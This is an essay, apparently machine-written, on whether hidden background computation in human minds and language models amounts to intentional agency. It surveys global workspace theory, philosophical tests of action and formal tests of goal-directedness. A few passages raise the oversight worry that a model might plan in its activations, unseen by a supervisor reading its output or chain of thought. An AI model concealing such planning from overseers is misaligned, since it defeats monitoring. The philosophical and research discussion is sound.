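# Does unreported background computation in minds and models count as intentional agency?

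## The question and its terms

Background computation is processing that a mind or machine carries out alongside whatever it is attending to or saying, and does not report. A person reading a newspaper is also staying upright, breathing and turning marks into words, and could not explain how. Language models, the artificial neural networks that write text, do most of their computation without leaving a trace of it in what they write. People agree that this hidden processing happens but disagree about whether any of it amounts to agency. Some processes within brains and models may have goals of their own and choose means to achieve them while the rest of the system is doing something else. Or it may be that only the whole person or the whole model ever pursues a goal.

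The answer affects what one should do about a mind that works against itself. Suppose someone resolves every evening to be asleep by eleven and is still on their phone at one. If the cause is a simple association between the phone and relief, moving the phone to another room will probably help, because the association doesn't include a plan to get it back. A process that plans might still lead them to fetch it. The answer also matters to anyone who supervises a language model by reading its output, since stray computation missing from that output is much less worrying than a second planner.

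### Three positions

The serial view is that planning uses the whole system. Planning here means modelling how things would turn out under different choices, and working back from the desired outcome to the choice that leads there. On this view, a brain has one set of machinery for planning, which serves one goal at a time. A person might plan how to get food, then how to meet a deadline, then how to act on a grudge. The serial view takes this to be one agent changing goals, even if it looks like several agents in one head.

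Goals that are out of the seat still compete in parallel to get into it, but by association rather than strategy. Take someone drafting a blunt email. Past arguments have attached a bad feeling to bluntness, and past successes have attached a good one to getting the point across. As the writer pictures different wordings, the expected reward rises and falls, and at some point they shut the laptop. Each feeling responds only to what the writer is imagining at that moment, and neither involves a forecast of what the other will do, though from the inside this can feel like two parties fighting for control. If there ever was a plot, the serial view holds that the whole person devised it earlier, with full attention, to serve one goal, and then forgot about it.

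People who hold the background view think this badly underrates hidden computation. They think much of it is powerful, coherent and intentional, and runs on its own schedule. For the person with the phone, tiredness and the wish for tomorrow to go well are both reasons to go to bed, while dread of tomorrow is a reason to stay up, because going to sleep brings tomorrow closer. On the background view, these are separate evaluations running in parallel rather than items on one person's list, and any central planning has to take their results as input.

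A defender of the serial view can accept that the voting happens but reply that it involves very little modelling, predicting or planning, perhaps a thousandth of what goes into deliberate thought (a rough guess). That seems right, but it makes agency a matter of degree, and people often call a bacterium an agent. A human drive presumably does at least as much modelling as a bacterium, which makes it awkward to deny that the drive is an agent too.

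The bidding view is an intermediate position. It keeps the single seat of control but has subagents bid for it, where a subagent is a sub-process with its own goals and the means to pursue them. This view differs from the serial view if a subagent can time its bid for when its rivals are weak. If a bid is just a number, such as the reward the brain currently expects from eating, the two views describe the same thing in different words. Someone on a tight budget who wants a pizza might rush to order it so that they don't have time to think about the money. A stronger craving would explain the order but not the rush, which looks like a move against an opponent. Defenders of the serial view can still answer that the wish for pizza held the seat, so the whole person did the rushing, and for those thirty seconds simply wanted pizza and preferred not to think about money. That answer is harder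 to apply to self-deception, in which people seem to hide their own motives from themselves with some skill.

Nobody in this debate denies that parallel processing is powerful, and all three views are compatible with a single main seat of control. The disagreement is over what *goal*, *coherent* and *intentional* mean, and over a neuroscience theory that the serial view relies on.

### Global workspace theory

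Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons might implement it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a recent statement of it. It goes roughly like this:

1. The brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on. They work at the same time, quickly, and largely cut off from one another.
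2. Their results compete for entry into a small shared store, the workspace. What the workspace already holds affects what gets in next.
3. The winning content goes out to all the processors, so that any of them can use it. This is the broadcast. The processors that produce speech receive it too, which is why people can talk about what they are conscious of.
4. The workspace holds very little. While one content occupies it, others wait or never get in.

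The fourth step explains some familiar failures. People who are concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit, and a task that occupies the workspace can delay awareness of a second stimulus by hundreds of milliseconds. When a stimulus crosses into awareness, brain activity jumps about a quarter of a second later into a strong, sustained state across much of the cortex, a pattern Dehaene and colleagues call ignition. A stimulus that stays below the threshold sets off a local wave that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes produces ignition and sometimes doesn't, with few intermediate responses.

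The theory concerns what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness. A mental state has it when its content is available for reasoning, for controlling action and for report. Whether being in that state also feels like something is a separate issue, and the question of hidden agency doesn't depend on it. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, whose commentary appeared alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues, regard the theory's picture of separate modules and uniform broadcast as contested even for the human brain, and probably idealised.

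The theory supports the serial view less than it first seems to. A narrow workspace ensures one planner at a time only if planning requires the workspace, and none of the four steps guarantees that it does. The processors in step 1 can do sophisticated work, and the theory as stated does not rule out one of them running its own small planner.

The missing premise has some support. When a tone is repeatedly paired with a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone. Dehaene and colleagues report that people can learn this without awareness if the tone and the puff overlap, but that a gap of a second or two between them makes conscious access necessary. They draw a similar distinction for sequences of sounds. If the sequence AAAAB is played repeatedly, a system that tracks only which sound usually follows which will still fail to predict the final B, while one that has learned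 the whole pattern will expect it. Brains respond to unexpected transitions between sounds even in sleep and coma, but grasping the whole pattern depends on consciousness.

Planning requires holding on to something and combining it with what comes later, so this is decent evidence for the serial view. But it is indirect, because the experiments used tones and puffs of air, not goals. A brain that can't bridge a two-second gap for an unfamiliar tone might manage it for something it has practised for years.

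### What happens inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given some text, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run of the model is called a forward pass.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes what happens during a pass. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which the paper calls the residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn reads from this vector and adds to it. The vector starts out encoding little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the scores for the next token. The vector's values between those two points are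 the model's internal activations, and nearly all of what one would want to call its background computation happens there.

Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought or a scratchpad. This is ordinary text, made of tokens, and a supervisor can read it. But *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stresses that a model can also work with a concept in its activations without writing it anywhere.

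One relevant difference between the brain and these models is that feedback loops among neurons sustain the content of the human workspace, while a forward pass runs from the first layer to the last without looping back. Dehaene and colleagues point to two features that reduce this difference. Successive layers can carry out successive steps of a calculation, and each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which creates a kind of loop. Gurnee and colleagues report that something like a workspace still forms in such models during training.

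### Goal, coherent, intentional

The claim that "a lot of intentional, coherent computation happens asynchronously in the background" can be obviously true or startling, depending on how one interprets its terms.

A process runs *asynchronously* if it runs on its own schedule and delivers its result when the result is ready, whatever the rest of the system is doing by then. People tend to hear the word as "in parallel", which only means that processes run at the same time. The parts of the brain that work out the colour and the shape of an approaching bus run in parallel, but both keep pace with the bus. Remembering a name the morning after it escaped you at dinner would be a better example of asynchronous work, if something was in fact working on it overnight. Language models do an enormous amount of computation in parallel, but in a strict order. Each layer finishes before the next begins,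 and the network computes nothing between passes. The closest they come to delivering a result late is computing something at one token position and using it many positions later.

Some unreported contents could be reported, while others are unreportable. Someone who spends a bus ride silently planning a surprise party has an unreported plan, but could describe it if a trustworthy friend asked. An unreportable content is involved when a visual illusion changes how large an object looks and what people say about its size, but they can still reach for it as if they had judged its size correctly. They can't put the estimate that guides the hand into words. Only the unreportable case is a problem for the serial view, because the party plan went through the workspace like any other deliberate thought and nobody happened to ask about it. So the lack of a report alone is weak evidence for a hidden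 planner. The background view requires a plan that never reached the workspace, and that people therefore could not have reported even at the time.

People confuse *goal* with *function* in much the same way. A function is what evolution, training or a designer shaped a process to do. A heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't represent blood. A goal is a state that a process represents and steers towards, changing its means when circumstances change. A thermostat is a borderline case. It registers the gap between the actual temperature and the set one and acts to close it, but it has only one means of doing so, which it keeps using even with the windows open. Nearly every process in a brain has a function. If having a function were enough for having a goal, hidden agency would be everywhere and there would be nothing to argue about.

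The dispute is about *intentional* in its everyday sense, in which a person trips you intentionally or by accident. Philosophers have made the word needlessly confusing by using *intentionality* for the property of being about something. A pattern of activity in the visual system can be about your grandmother's face, and so be intentional in that second sense, without doing anything on purpose. Language models also contain many activations that are about things.

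The last term, *coherent*, has a loose sense and a strict one. Associations are coherent in the loose sense that we can understand them. For example, bluntness now feels bad because it led to rows. In the stricter and more useful sense, a system is coherent if its choices are consistent and don't defeat each other. By that standard, the person who is still up at one in the morning because they fear tomorrow, and who makes tomorrow worse by staying up, is not coherent. Someone who holds the background view might take this as a sign of two coherent subagents pulling in opposite directions. It might equally be one system with two badly matched associations. To tell these apart, one would have to examine each pull separately and ask whether its effects together amount to a sensible pursuit of some goal.

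### The broken coffee machine

Processes also differ in whether they are managed or unmanaged. A process often needs something it can't get by itself, and may start a second process to get it. If the second process is closely managed, it works within a set domain and some options are closed to it. It loses resources when it acts against its manager, which can alter it or shut it down at will. An unmanaged process has none of these limits and pushes towards its goal wherever that leads. Most real cases would fall between the two. The first process can also rely on trust, by selecting a helper that is already disposed to be open and cooperative and then leaving it alone. The word "managed" can suggest more active control than there is, since many processes stay within bounds only because selection shaped them that way.

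Suppose that a process in someone's head has the goal of getting caffeine. It selects coffee and starts a second process to get some. The second process brings the person to the kitchen, but the coffee machine is broken, so the first process switches to tea. What would the second process have to do next to count as an agent?

If the process has the person press the button again, or stops, nothing yet distinguishes it from a stored sequence of movements. If it instead steers the person to a jar of instant coffee or a café before the switch to tea, the means have changed while the end has stayed fixed, as the definition of a goal requires. The obstacle also has to be new, because "if the machine is broken, go to the café" could be a step stored the last time the machine broke. The more kinds of new obstacle the process gets around, the less plausible the stored-sequence explanation becomes,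 since the brain would have needed a stored response to each of them.

When the person switches to tea, an unmanaged coffee process would resist by keeping the café in mind or making the tea seem not worth the trouble. Such resistance is a poor guide to agency in both directions. Habits can also persist after they stop serving a purpose, so people who have just finished a cup of tea can find themselves standing at the coffee machine. And a well-managed agent gives way when its manager changes course, so a coffee process that stops without resistance may have been planning until then. Resistance is informative about management, but the rerouting matters more for agency.

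The person in the kitchen almost certainly noticed that the machine was broken. A surprise like that easily enters the workspace, and once it is there the whole system can think of the café. The serial view can then explain the rerouting with one planner that was working on coffee, and "the coffee process" is just a name for what that planner was doing at the time. The rerouting would support the background view only if it happened while something else, such as a difficult phone call, filled the workspace, and if it arrived at a means the person had not already worked out. If people regularly ended such calls in the queue at an unfamiliar café, with no memory of deciding to go there, the serial view would face a serious problem. Its defenders could still say that the decision was conscious but brief, and that the person forgot it. This reply is hard to rule out because a forgotten decision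 and a decision that never reached the workspace leave the same gap in what the person can report.

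## Philosophical tests of whether a process acts

Philosophers have proposed several tests to distinguish what an agent does from what merely happens in it. They mostly had whole people or animals in mind, but each test can also be applied to a hidden process, such as one that steers someone to a café when the coffee machine breaks. The tests give different results, partly because some would rule out hidden agents before any experiment is run.

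### Only whole people act

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett distinguished two levels of explaining what someone does. Personal-level explanations refer to people and their sensations, beliefs, wants and intentions, while subpersonal ones refer to brains and events in the nervous system. "The cook pulled her hand off the stove because it hurt" is a complete explanation at the personal level, and in Dennett's view, anyone who goes on to describe the nerves in her arm has changed the subject.

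Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends this position against Dennett himself, who later gave up much of it. She contrasts people with gases, whose behaviour can be explained by the gas laws and also, at a lower level, by the motion of their molecules. She thinks nothing similar is possible for people, because explaining an action by someone's reasons shows why it made sense to do it, and no list of neural events can show that.

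Her main argument starts from Descartes, who thought that the soul moves the body by pushing on a gland in the middle of the brain. Presumably the soul wants to move the hand rather than the gland, but the gland is the only thing it can move directly. An agent that moves one thing by means of another has to know how the second affects the first, as a bell-ringer knows that pulling the rope rings the bell, and the soul doesn't know how moving the gland moves the hand.

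Replacing the soul with a region of the brain doesn't solve the problem. The region is far from the hand, and it doesn't know how nerves work muscles either. The problem doesn't arise for a person, because she doesn't move her hand by performing some other action. The only answer to how she does it is that she just can. Hornsby concludes that we can see agency only when we look at whole people.

On this view the café process is not an agent, whatever it does when the machine breaks. Hornsby denies that it literally has beliefs and goals, but she accepts that psychologists may treat it as if it did, and she thinks that doing so can help explain how people come to have their abilities.

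The weak point is the claim that "she just can". A process that can use the motor system might also just be able to get a hand moved. The person is as ignorant about nerves as the process is, so it's unclear why that ignorance should disqualify only the process. One could answer that only a whole person has the kind of reasons that turn a movement into an action, but that comes close to assuming what the argument was supposed to establish.

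In a related criticism from 2003, the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused cognitive psychologists of the mereological fallacy, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains as crediting a part with something that only makes sense for the whole. They argued that only a whole person, not a brain region, can decide or guess, just as only a whole team can win a match.

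Some properties do pass from wholes to parts, though. A red wall, for example, usually has red bricks. The charge therefore needs a separate argument for each verb. Dennett replied in 2007 that for many verbs the evidence counts against the charge. He called it a surprising empirical discovery that parts of our brains do things strikingly like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions, and he thought the likeness was close enough "to warrant stretching ordinary usage to cover it".

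This reply is good but limited, because it justifies using a word only to the extent that the two cases are alike. Neuroscientists say that some cells in the visual system "prefer" vertical lines. They mean that the cells fire more when a vertical line appears, and nobody concludes that the cells have desires. To find out whether a hidden process plans in more than this sense, we have to look at what it does.

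Philosophers also disagree about where the personal level stops. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two criteria. The first is that a capacity belongs to the person if they are conscious of it. This seems too strict. English speakers reliably say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", and we credit them with this ability even though most don't know there is a rule. The second is that a capacity belongs to the person if it is integrated, meaning that it shapes their behaviour in the appropriate way.

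The choice between them can determine how we describe an experiment. Jiang and colleagues (2006) showed people nude images in one eye while rapidly changing patterns in the other eye kept them from being aware of the images. People reported seeing no nudes, but their attention still responded to the male or female images in line with their own preferences. The measurements are consistent with saying either that the people perceived the images or that only a subsystem did.

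Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, concludes that there is no personal level. Philosophers have identified personal-level states by many marks, such as being conscious, being open to introspection and belonging to the whole organism. Rupert argues that good models of intelligent behaviour mix states that have these marks with states that lack them, and gain nothing from sorting the two into levels. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, argues more narrowly that psychiatric theory and practice don't fit the rule that only whole agents have beliefs and desires.

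The distinction can't rule out hidden agents by itself, even if one doesn't go as far as Rupert. It still marks the difference between a person's own goal and one that is only somewhere in the person.

### The connection principle

John Searle proposed a more basic test in 1990. According to his connection principle, a state is genuinely about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. A process none of whose states could ever become conscious would then represent nothing, and so could have no goal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

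1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape, which means that it presents its object in one way and not another. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, though the liquid is the same.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons don't fix the aspectual shape. The person reaches for the same glass either way, and no description of firing cells settles that the desire is for water as opposed to H2O.
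3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except neurons.
4. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only through its capacity to cause a conscious state that has one.

Ordinary unconscious beliefs pass this test. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is in France and could bring it to mind on waking. Rules that nobody could ever become aware of following don't pass. For example, when you turn your head while looking at a lamp, your eyes swing the other way and keep the image steady. Searle thought that this was only a mechanism and that the brain wasn't following a rule about steady images, even though steady images are useful.

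Searle compared this with a plant that turns towards the sun. A hormone makes one side of the stem grow faster, and plants that turn this way are more likely to survive. This explanation doesn't require the plant to want light. In the terms used earlier, the plant's mechanism has a function but no goal, and Searle complained that cognitive scientists kept mistaking functions for goals.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose that an unconscious state leads someone to look for taps and bottles, and that its effects don't change when they learn some chemistry. That would be a reason to say that the state represents water as water rather than as H2O. Searle could reply that such behavioural evidence always fits several descriptions, and that his point was about what makes a description true, whatever the evidence for it. Someone who thinks that a state's content consists in how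 the brain uses it will not accept this, because they think the use makes the description true.

Searle's requirement that a mental state be accessible to consciousness "in principle" is also unclear. He allowed that a state might retain its content even when repression or a brain injury keeps it from consciousness, but then it's hard to say what would make a state permanently inaccessible. If a state passes because we can imagine a surgeon adding the missing brain connection, almost any neural state might pass. Counting only existing connections would exclude some of the states cut off by injury, which Searle wanted to keep.

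The background view requires plans that never reach the workspace. We can't use Searle's connection principle to tell whether such plans exist until we know what counts as accessible to consciousness "in principle". His warning against mistaking functions for goals doesn't depend on the principle and is worth keeping.

### The intentional stance

Shortly after *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett began to develop a test that ignores both consciousness and the difference between parts and wholes. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Two simpler alternatives are the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts that a thing will work as its designer or evolution shaped it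 to.

On one test, a process has goals if treating it as an agent predicts things that simpler descriptions miss. Someone who has never seen a chess program's code can predict that it will rescue its threatened queen, but could not predict this by studying the currents in its chips. Treating an alarm clock as an agent that wants to wake you at seven and believes it is only six predicts nothing more than knowing how you set it, and takes more effort. Dennett was willing to treat even alarm clocks and thermostats as agents, so for him the difference was one of degree.

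Dennett's story of a digger wasp shows how a simpler description can predict behaviour better than one that credits the animal with a goal. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again, and may repeat this dozens of times. The behaviour resembles careful parenting, but only a fixed routine predicts the repetition. Later writers have pointed out that real wasps often break out of the loop, so the story underestimates them, but it is still a sound method to change the situation so that the routine and the goal predict different behaviour.

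Dennett also applied the stance to the parts of a person. Hornsby describes Dennett's strategy of dividing a person into subsystems and treating each as a small agent, then dividing those into less clever ones. This is meant to avoid an endless series of little people inside little people, since the division ends in parts so simple that nobody needs to treat them as agents. A coffee process could be one of the intermediate subsystems, with a goal even though it consists entirely of parts that have none.

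Hornsby objects that treating something as an agent doesn't make it one. Her word processor behaves as if it believed she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it has no beliefs. If believing were only a matter of being useful to treat as a believer, she and the word processor would differ only in degree, and she thinks they differ in kind. Dennett answered that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are real. Someone who refused to take that stance would miss something true about the world, just as someone who described a chess game only as moving bits of wood would miss the attack on the queen.

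The test can exclude the word processor, which makes it a weaker example than it looks. The rule "put a capital after a full stop" predicts everything that the program's supposed belief would predict. It also predicts the program's mistakes, such as an unwanted capital after "approx.", which an agent that knew what its user wanted would avoid. A system that made the mistakes of a misinformed agent would be much harder to dismiss.

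Verdicts from this test are provisional, because a process that seems too complicated to describe simply may have a simple description that nobody has found yet. Mathematical measures of goal-directedness are meant to make the comparison exact, but they too compare a goal only with the alternatives that someone has specified.

The other problem is that people often take computing power as a sign of agency. Hornsby points out that parts of the visual system almost instantly complete calculations that would take a person years by hand. This doesn't mean we can predict anything about them by attributing desires to them. Much of the evidence for powerful background computation shows only this kind of power, so by Dennett's test it is not evidence of hidden goals.

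### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt asked what separates the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it. The usual answer, which Donald Davidson had made popular, was that actions have the right mental causes, such as an intention or a reason. Frankfurt thought that no list of prior causes could be enough, and he looked at the movement itself instead. One of Davidson's own examples shows the problem with relying on prior causes. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man on purpose.

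Frankfurt concluded that whether a movement is an action depends on what happens while it is under way. A movement is purposive if something adjusts it to compensate for disturbances, and it is an action if the agent guides it.

The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out Frankfurt's reason for thinking that guidance doesn't need a sophisticated mind. A spider walking across the floor is moving its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them, the legs move but the spider isn't moving them. Frankfurt held that this is the same as the contrast between a person raising an arm and someone else lifting it. So whatever explains the contrast can't involve deliberation or any other concept that doesn't apply to spiders.

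*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions whether spiders really lack intentions. The objection is worth taking seriously because some jumping spiders reach their prey by detours during which they temporarily lose sight of it, which looks a lot like planning. But Frankfurt could have used a simpler organism as his example. Tyler Burge attributes what he calls primitive agency even to single-celled organisms that swim by beating their hairs in a coordinated way.

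The pupil of the eye is the more important example for hidden processes. It widens when the light fades and narrows when the light returns. This movement is purposive by Frankfurt's definition because something adjusts it to circumstances, but people don't widen their own pupils the way they raise an arm. A mechanism inside the person guides the movement. Brains are presumably full of such mechanisms, so finding that a hidden process corrects a movement as it happens doesn't show that the person is acting.

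Burge denies that the mechanism itself acts, because he holds that primitive agency belongs to the whole organism. Defenders of the serial view can use this to answer the awkward comparison between a human drive and a bacterium, since the bacterium is a whole organism and the drive isn't. Burge's position differs from Hornsby's because it is about organisms rather than people. Rupert notes that Burge prefers to speak of individuals and allows that some unconscious states belong to the individual.

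The best reason to give the organism's boundary so much weight is probably that a bacterium's behaviour serves the bacterium, whose survival depends on it, while a drive has no life of its own to preserve. This is a reason to attribute the drive's interests to the person, but it doesn't show that the drive can't model outcomes or choose between means. The argument is also hard to apply to software, because someone would first have to decide what counts as the whole system.

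Frankfurt's account is also incomplete because it doesn't explain what guidance by the agent consists in. Constant correction can't be necessary. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, and Frankfurt still counted this as guidance because the driver could step in. Di Nucci argues that this conflicts with Frankfurt's earlier and more famous work on responsibility. In that work, Frankfurt imagined someone who does something willingly, unaware that another person stands ready to force them if they waver. If guidance requires the ability to change course, it is doubtful that this person guides what they do.

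Applied to background computation, the example of the coasting driver raises the question of whether a person would notice the process when it mattered. Someone lost in thought could stop tapping their foot if they noticed it, but whether that amounts to guidance depends on whether they would notice when, for example, the person at the next desk began to glare. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* tries to use psychological research to give an empirical account of what guidance by the individual is.

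Frankfurt's broader lesson, that accounts of agency should not start with human deliberation, has held up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry accepts that beings that can't act intentionally may still have genuine agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds. She looks instead for the minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to count as agency.

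*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) proposes such a condition. It defines an agent as something that can model the counterfactual outcomes of its actions, meaning what would happen if it took them. Davoody Beni intends the definition to cover artificial agents as well as natural ones. This ability is close to what planning meant at the start, so an unconscious process that compared two routes to a café would qualify. The widening pupil wouldn't, and a bacterium probably wouldn't either. The condition is stricter than Frankfurt's in one respect, because it requires this ability, and looser than Hornsby's in another, because it doesn't mention whole people.

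### Consciousness and the power to stop

Some philosophers think any account of agency must include consciousness. Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, argues that volition is always conscious. He uses "volition" to mean the representation that starts a piece of behaviour and guides it while it happens. An intention to visit your aunt at Christmas can last for months while you think about other things, whereas the volition starts the trip and guides it.

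Bayne argues from three premises that there are no unconscious volitions. First, volition belongs to the person and not to a part of the person. Second, whatever belongs to the person must be able to contribute to central coordination, where judgements, desires and intentions bear on one another. Third, only conscious representations can contribute to this coordination.

He illustrates coordination with the example of someone who has sworn off sugar but reaches for a doughnut at an office party. They would hold back if they heard that it was poisoned, or that anyone who resisted would get a million dollars. The reaching is weak-willed, but everything the person knows can still affect it. In some patients with brain damage, a hand pursues a goal and this sort of knowledge makes no difference to what it does. Bayne denies that such cases involve a volition.

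The best-known evidence against him comes from Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note when they first became aware of the urge or decision to do so. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of electrical activity, the readiness potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. People reported becoming aware of the urge or decision only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. David Rosenthal took the activity in the roughly 350 milliseconds between to be a volition that was not yet conscious, and Alfred Mele also concluded that volitions needn't be conscious.

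Bayne gives two other readings of the readiness potential, one of which Mele suggested. It might be an urge, which doesn't always lead to movement. Researchers find the potential by averaging backwards from movements, so they can't tell how often the same build-up occurred without one. Or it might not reflect any mental event. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argue that brain activity drifts up and down at random and that a movement follows when it crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned at the crossing will produce an upward slope beforehand, even if nothing had been decided. These alternatives make Libet's results poor evidence for unconscious volition, and even an unconscious decision to flex a wrist half a second later would hardly be a plan.

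Absent-minded actions are harder for Bayne to explain. People pace around a room while their thoughts are elsewhere. They would stop if they saw a venomous snake, so the pacing responds to what they know. Bayne says that they remain aware of the pacing at the edge of consciousness. Perhaps they do, but as with the forgotten decision to go to the café, their reports can't establish whether they were aware.

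The third premise matters most for hidden agency, and it is close to the assumption the serial view needed about planning and the workspace. Bayne supports it by pointing to perception, where unconscious information can speed up or slow down processing but doesn't seem available for the person to weigh against other things. This support is reasonable, but experiments could still test the premise. Even if all three premises are true, a hidden process could plan without having a volition in Bayne's sense, because its planning wouldn't be the person's.

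Metzinger's *The Problem of Mental Action* makes a similar distinction within thinking, between mental action and mental behaviour. Doing a sum in your head and deliberately focusing on one voice in a crowd are both mental actions. You don't need to move, but you consciously represent a goal, that representation helps to bring the goal about, and you can stop. Mental behaviour can also be purposeful and useful, but it runs automatically and without a conscious goal. Metzinger's main example is mind-wandering.

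He puts most weight on the ability to end an activity, which he calls veto control. He argues that without it, you aren't autonomous in any interesting sense. You can't end mind wandering while it's happening, because you haven't noticed it.

Veto control measures whether a person can stop a process, which is easy to test by asking them to try. It doesn't show whether the process has a goal. A process outside a person's control may have no goal, like a tune stuck in the head, or it may have one, as a hidden planner might. Metzinger's distinction leaves room for both cases, since he allows mental behaviour to be purposeful.

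Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, thinks that requiring consciousness at the time of acting excludes too many intentional actions. Many psychologists divide thought into fast, automatic processes and slow, effortful ones. If only the slow processes produced intentional actions, very little of what people do would be intentional. Schlosser cites a rough estimate that people consciously control about five per cent of their behaviour, and few people would say that they do so little on purpose.

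Davidson imagined a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. Even if her mind is on something else, adding the spice still seems intentional, and Schlosser gives two reasons. If asked, she could say what she was doing and why. She has also done it many times before, at least sometimes with the conscious aim of improving the stew. So he counts an automatic action as derivatively intentional if it comes from a habit that the person formed by acting with a conscious intention, or consciously endorsed later. The intention must also still be accessible, and the person must still be willing to endorse it.

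Someone might absorb from the people around them an association between a certain accent and being curt, without ever noticing or approving of it. When they hear the accent, a goal of being curt becomes active, and they find a way of being curt that suits the occasion. Schlosser calls this behavior goal-directed but not intentional. If there are hidden planners whose goals were never conscious, he would have to classify their behavior the same way.

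Oddly, his use of history implies that two people could have the same mechanism in their heads and behave in the same way, yet only one would be acting intentionally, because only one once chose the habit. That distinction makes sense for deciding who is answerable for the behaviour, but it doesn't describe what the mechanism is doing now, which is the same in both people. Bayne's first premise has the same limitation, so it is better to ask about ownership separately.

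### Four questions for any case

None of these accounts is sufficient alone, but much of what is useful in them can be expressed as four questions about any process in a brain or a model. A process can do well on one question and badly on the others.

1. **Does the process represent an outcome?** A function isn't enough, as the plant that turns towards the sun shows. Something in the process has to stand for the result, and changing that something should change what the process works towards. Davoody Beni would ask for more, namely that the process models what would follow from different choices.
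2. **Does it change its means?** The obstacle should be new, and it should be one for which a routine and a goal predict different behaviour. Moving the wasp's cricket was meant to be an obstacle of this kind.
3. **Does it guide itself?** It should correct its course as it goes along, without the person's attention or another process making the corrections. The pupil passes this question, so a pass here means little without a pass on the first two.
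4. **Whose goal is it?** The goal might belong to the person, because they endorsed it or because it responds to everything else they know and want. It might belong to the process alone. Or it might exist only in the description of an observer who finds it convenient.

A driver who means to stop at the pharmacy might get absorbed in a conversation and end up at home. The process that controlled the car kept it in its lane and took every turn correctly, so it certainly corrected its own errors. It may not have represented home, since a chain of landmarks could have prompted each turn. A closed road would test this, but it would probably also end the conversation, and then the driver, rather than the background process, would find another route. As for whose goal it was, the driver wants to go home on most evenings and formed the habit by doing so, but this time they wanted to go to the pharmacy.

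## Formal tests of goals and coherence

The driver who ended up at home instead of the pharmacy may have been steering towards home or responding to one landmark after another. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have proposed calculations to settle questions like this, and all of them start from Dennett's intentional stance. An older test from decision theory checks whether a system's choices are consistent with each other.

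### A goal against a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the question as a problem in statistics. A device description lists how a system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly picks good means to it. Given a record of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, one works out how probable the outputs were under each type of description:

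$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the goals the observer has listed, and $M_d$ is the same average over device descriptions. Both types start with equal odds. In the idealised version, a device description of $\ell$ bits has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. A long list of special rules will therefore usually score lower than a short statement of a goal that predicts the same behaviour.

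They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description had the triangle reacting only to the square in front and its own last move, while the agent description had it heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach.

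In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for the green one. The test favoured the agent description only if the hypotheses included agents that sometimes change goals. The serial view describes a person as a single agent of this kind. But two agents taking turns controlling the triangle would have produced the same track, and the hypotheses did not include that possibility.

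A thermostat scores near the middle because "switch the heating on when it's colder than the setting" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a more worrying case for anyone looking for hidden planners. One of its networks plays well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, but it looks like an agent because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its huge list of weights. A well-practised human habit could look like an agent for the same reason.

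### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a record of what a system did can make an accident look like a goal. For example, a rock can block a pipe perfectly because it happens to be the right size. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its way of choosing, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. If someone widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same size, so it is not an agent.

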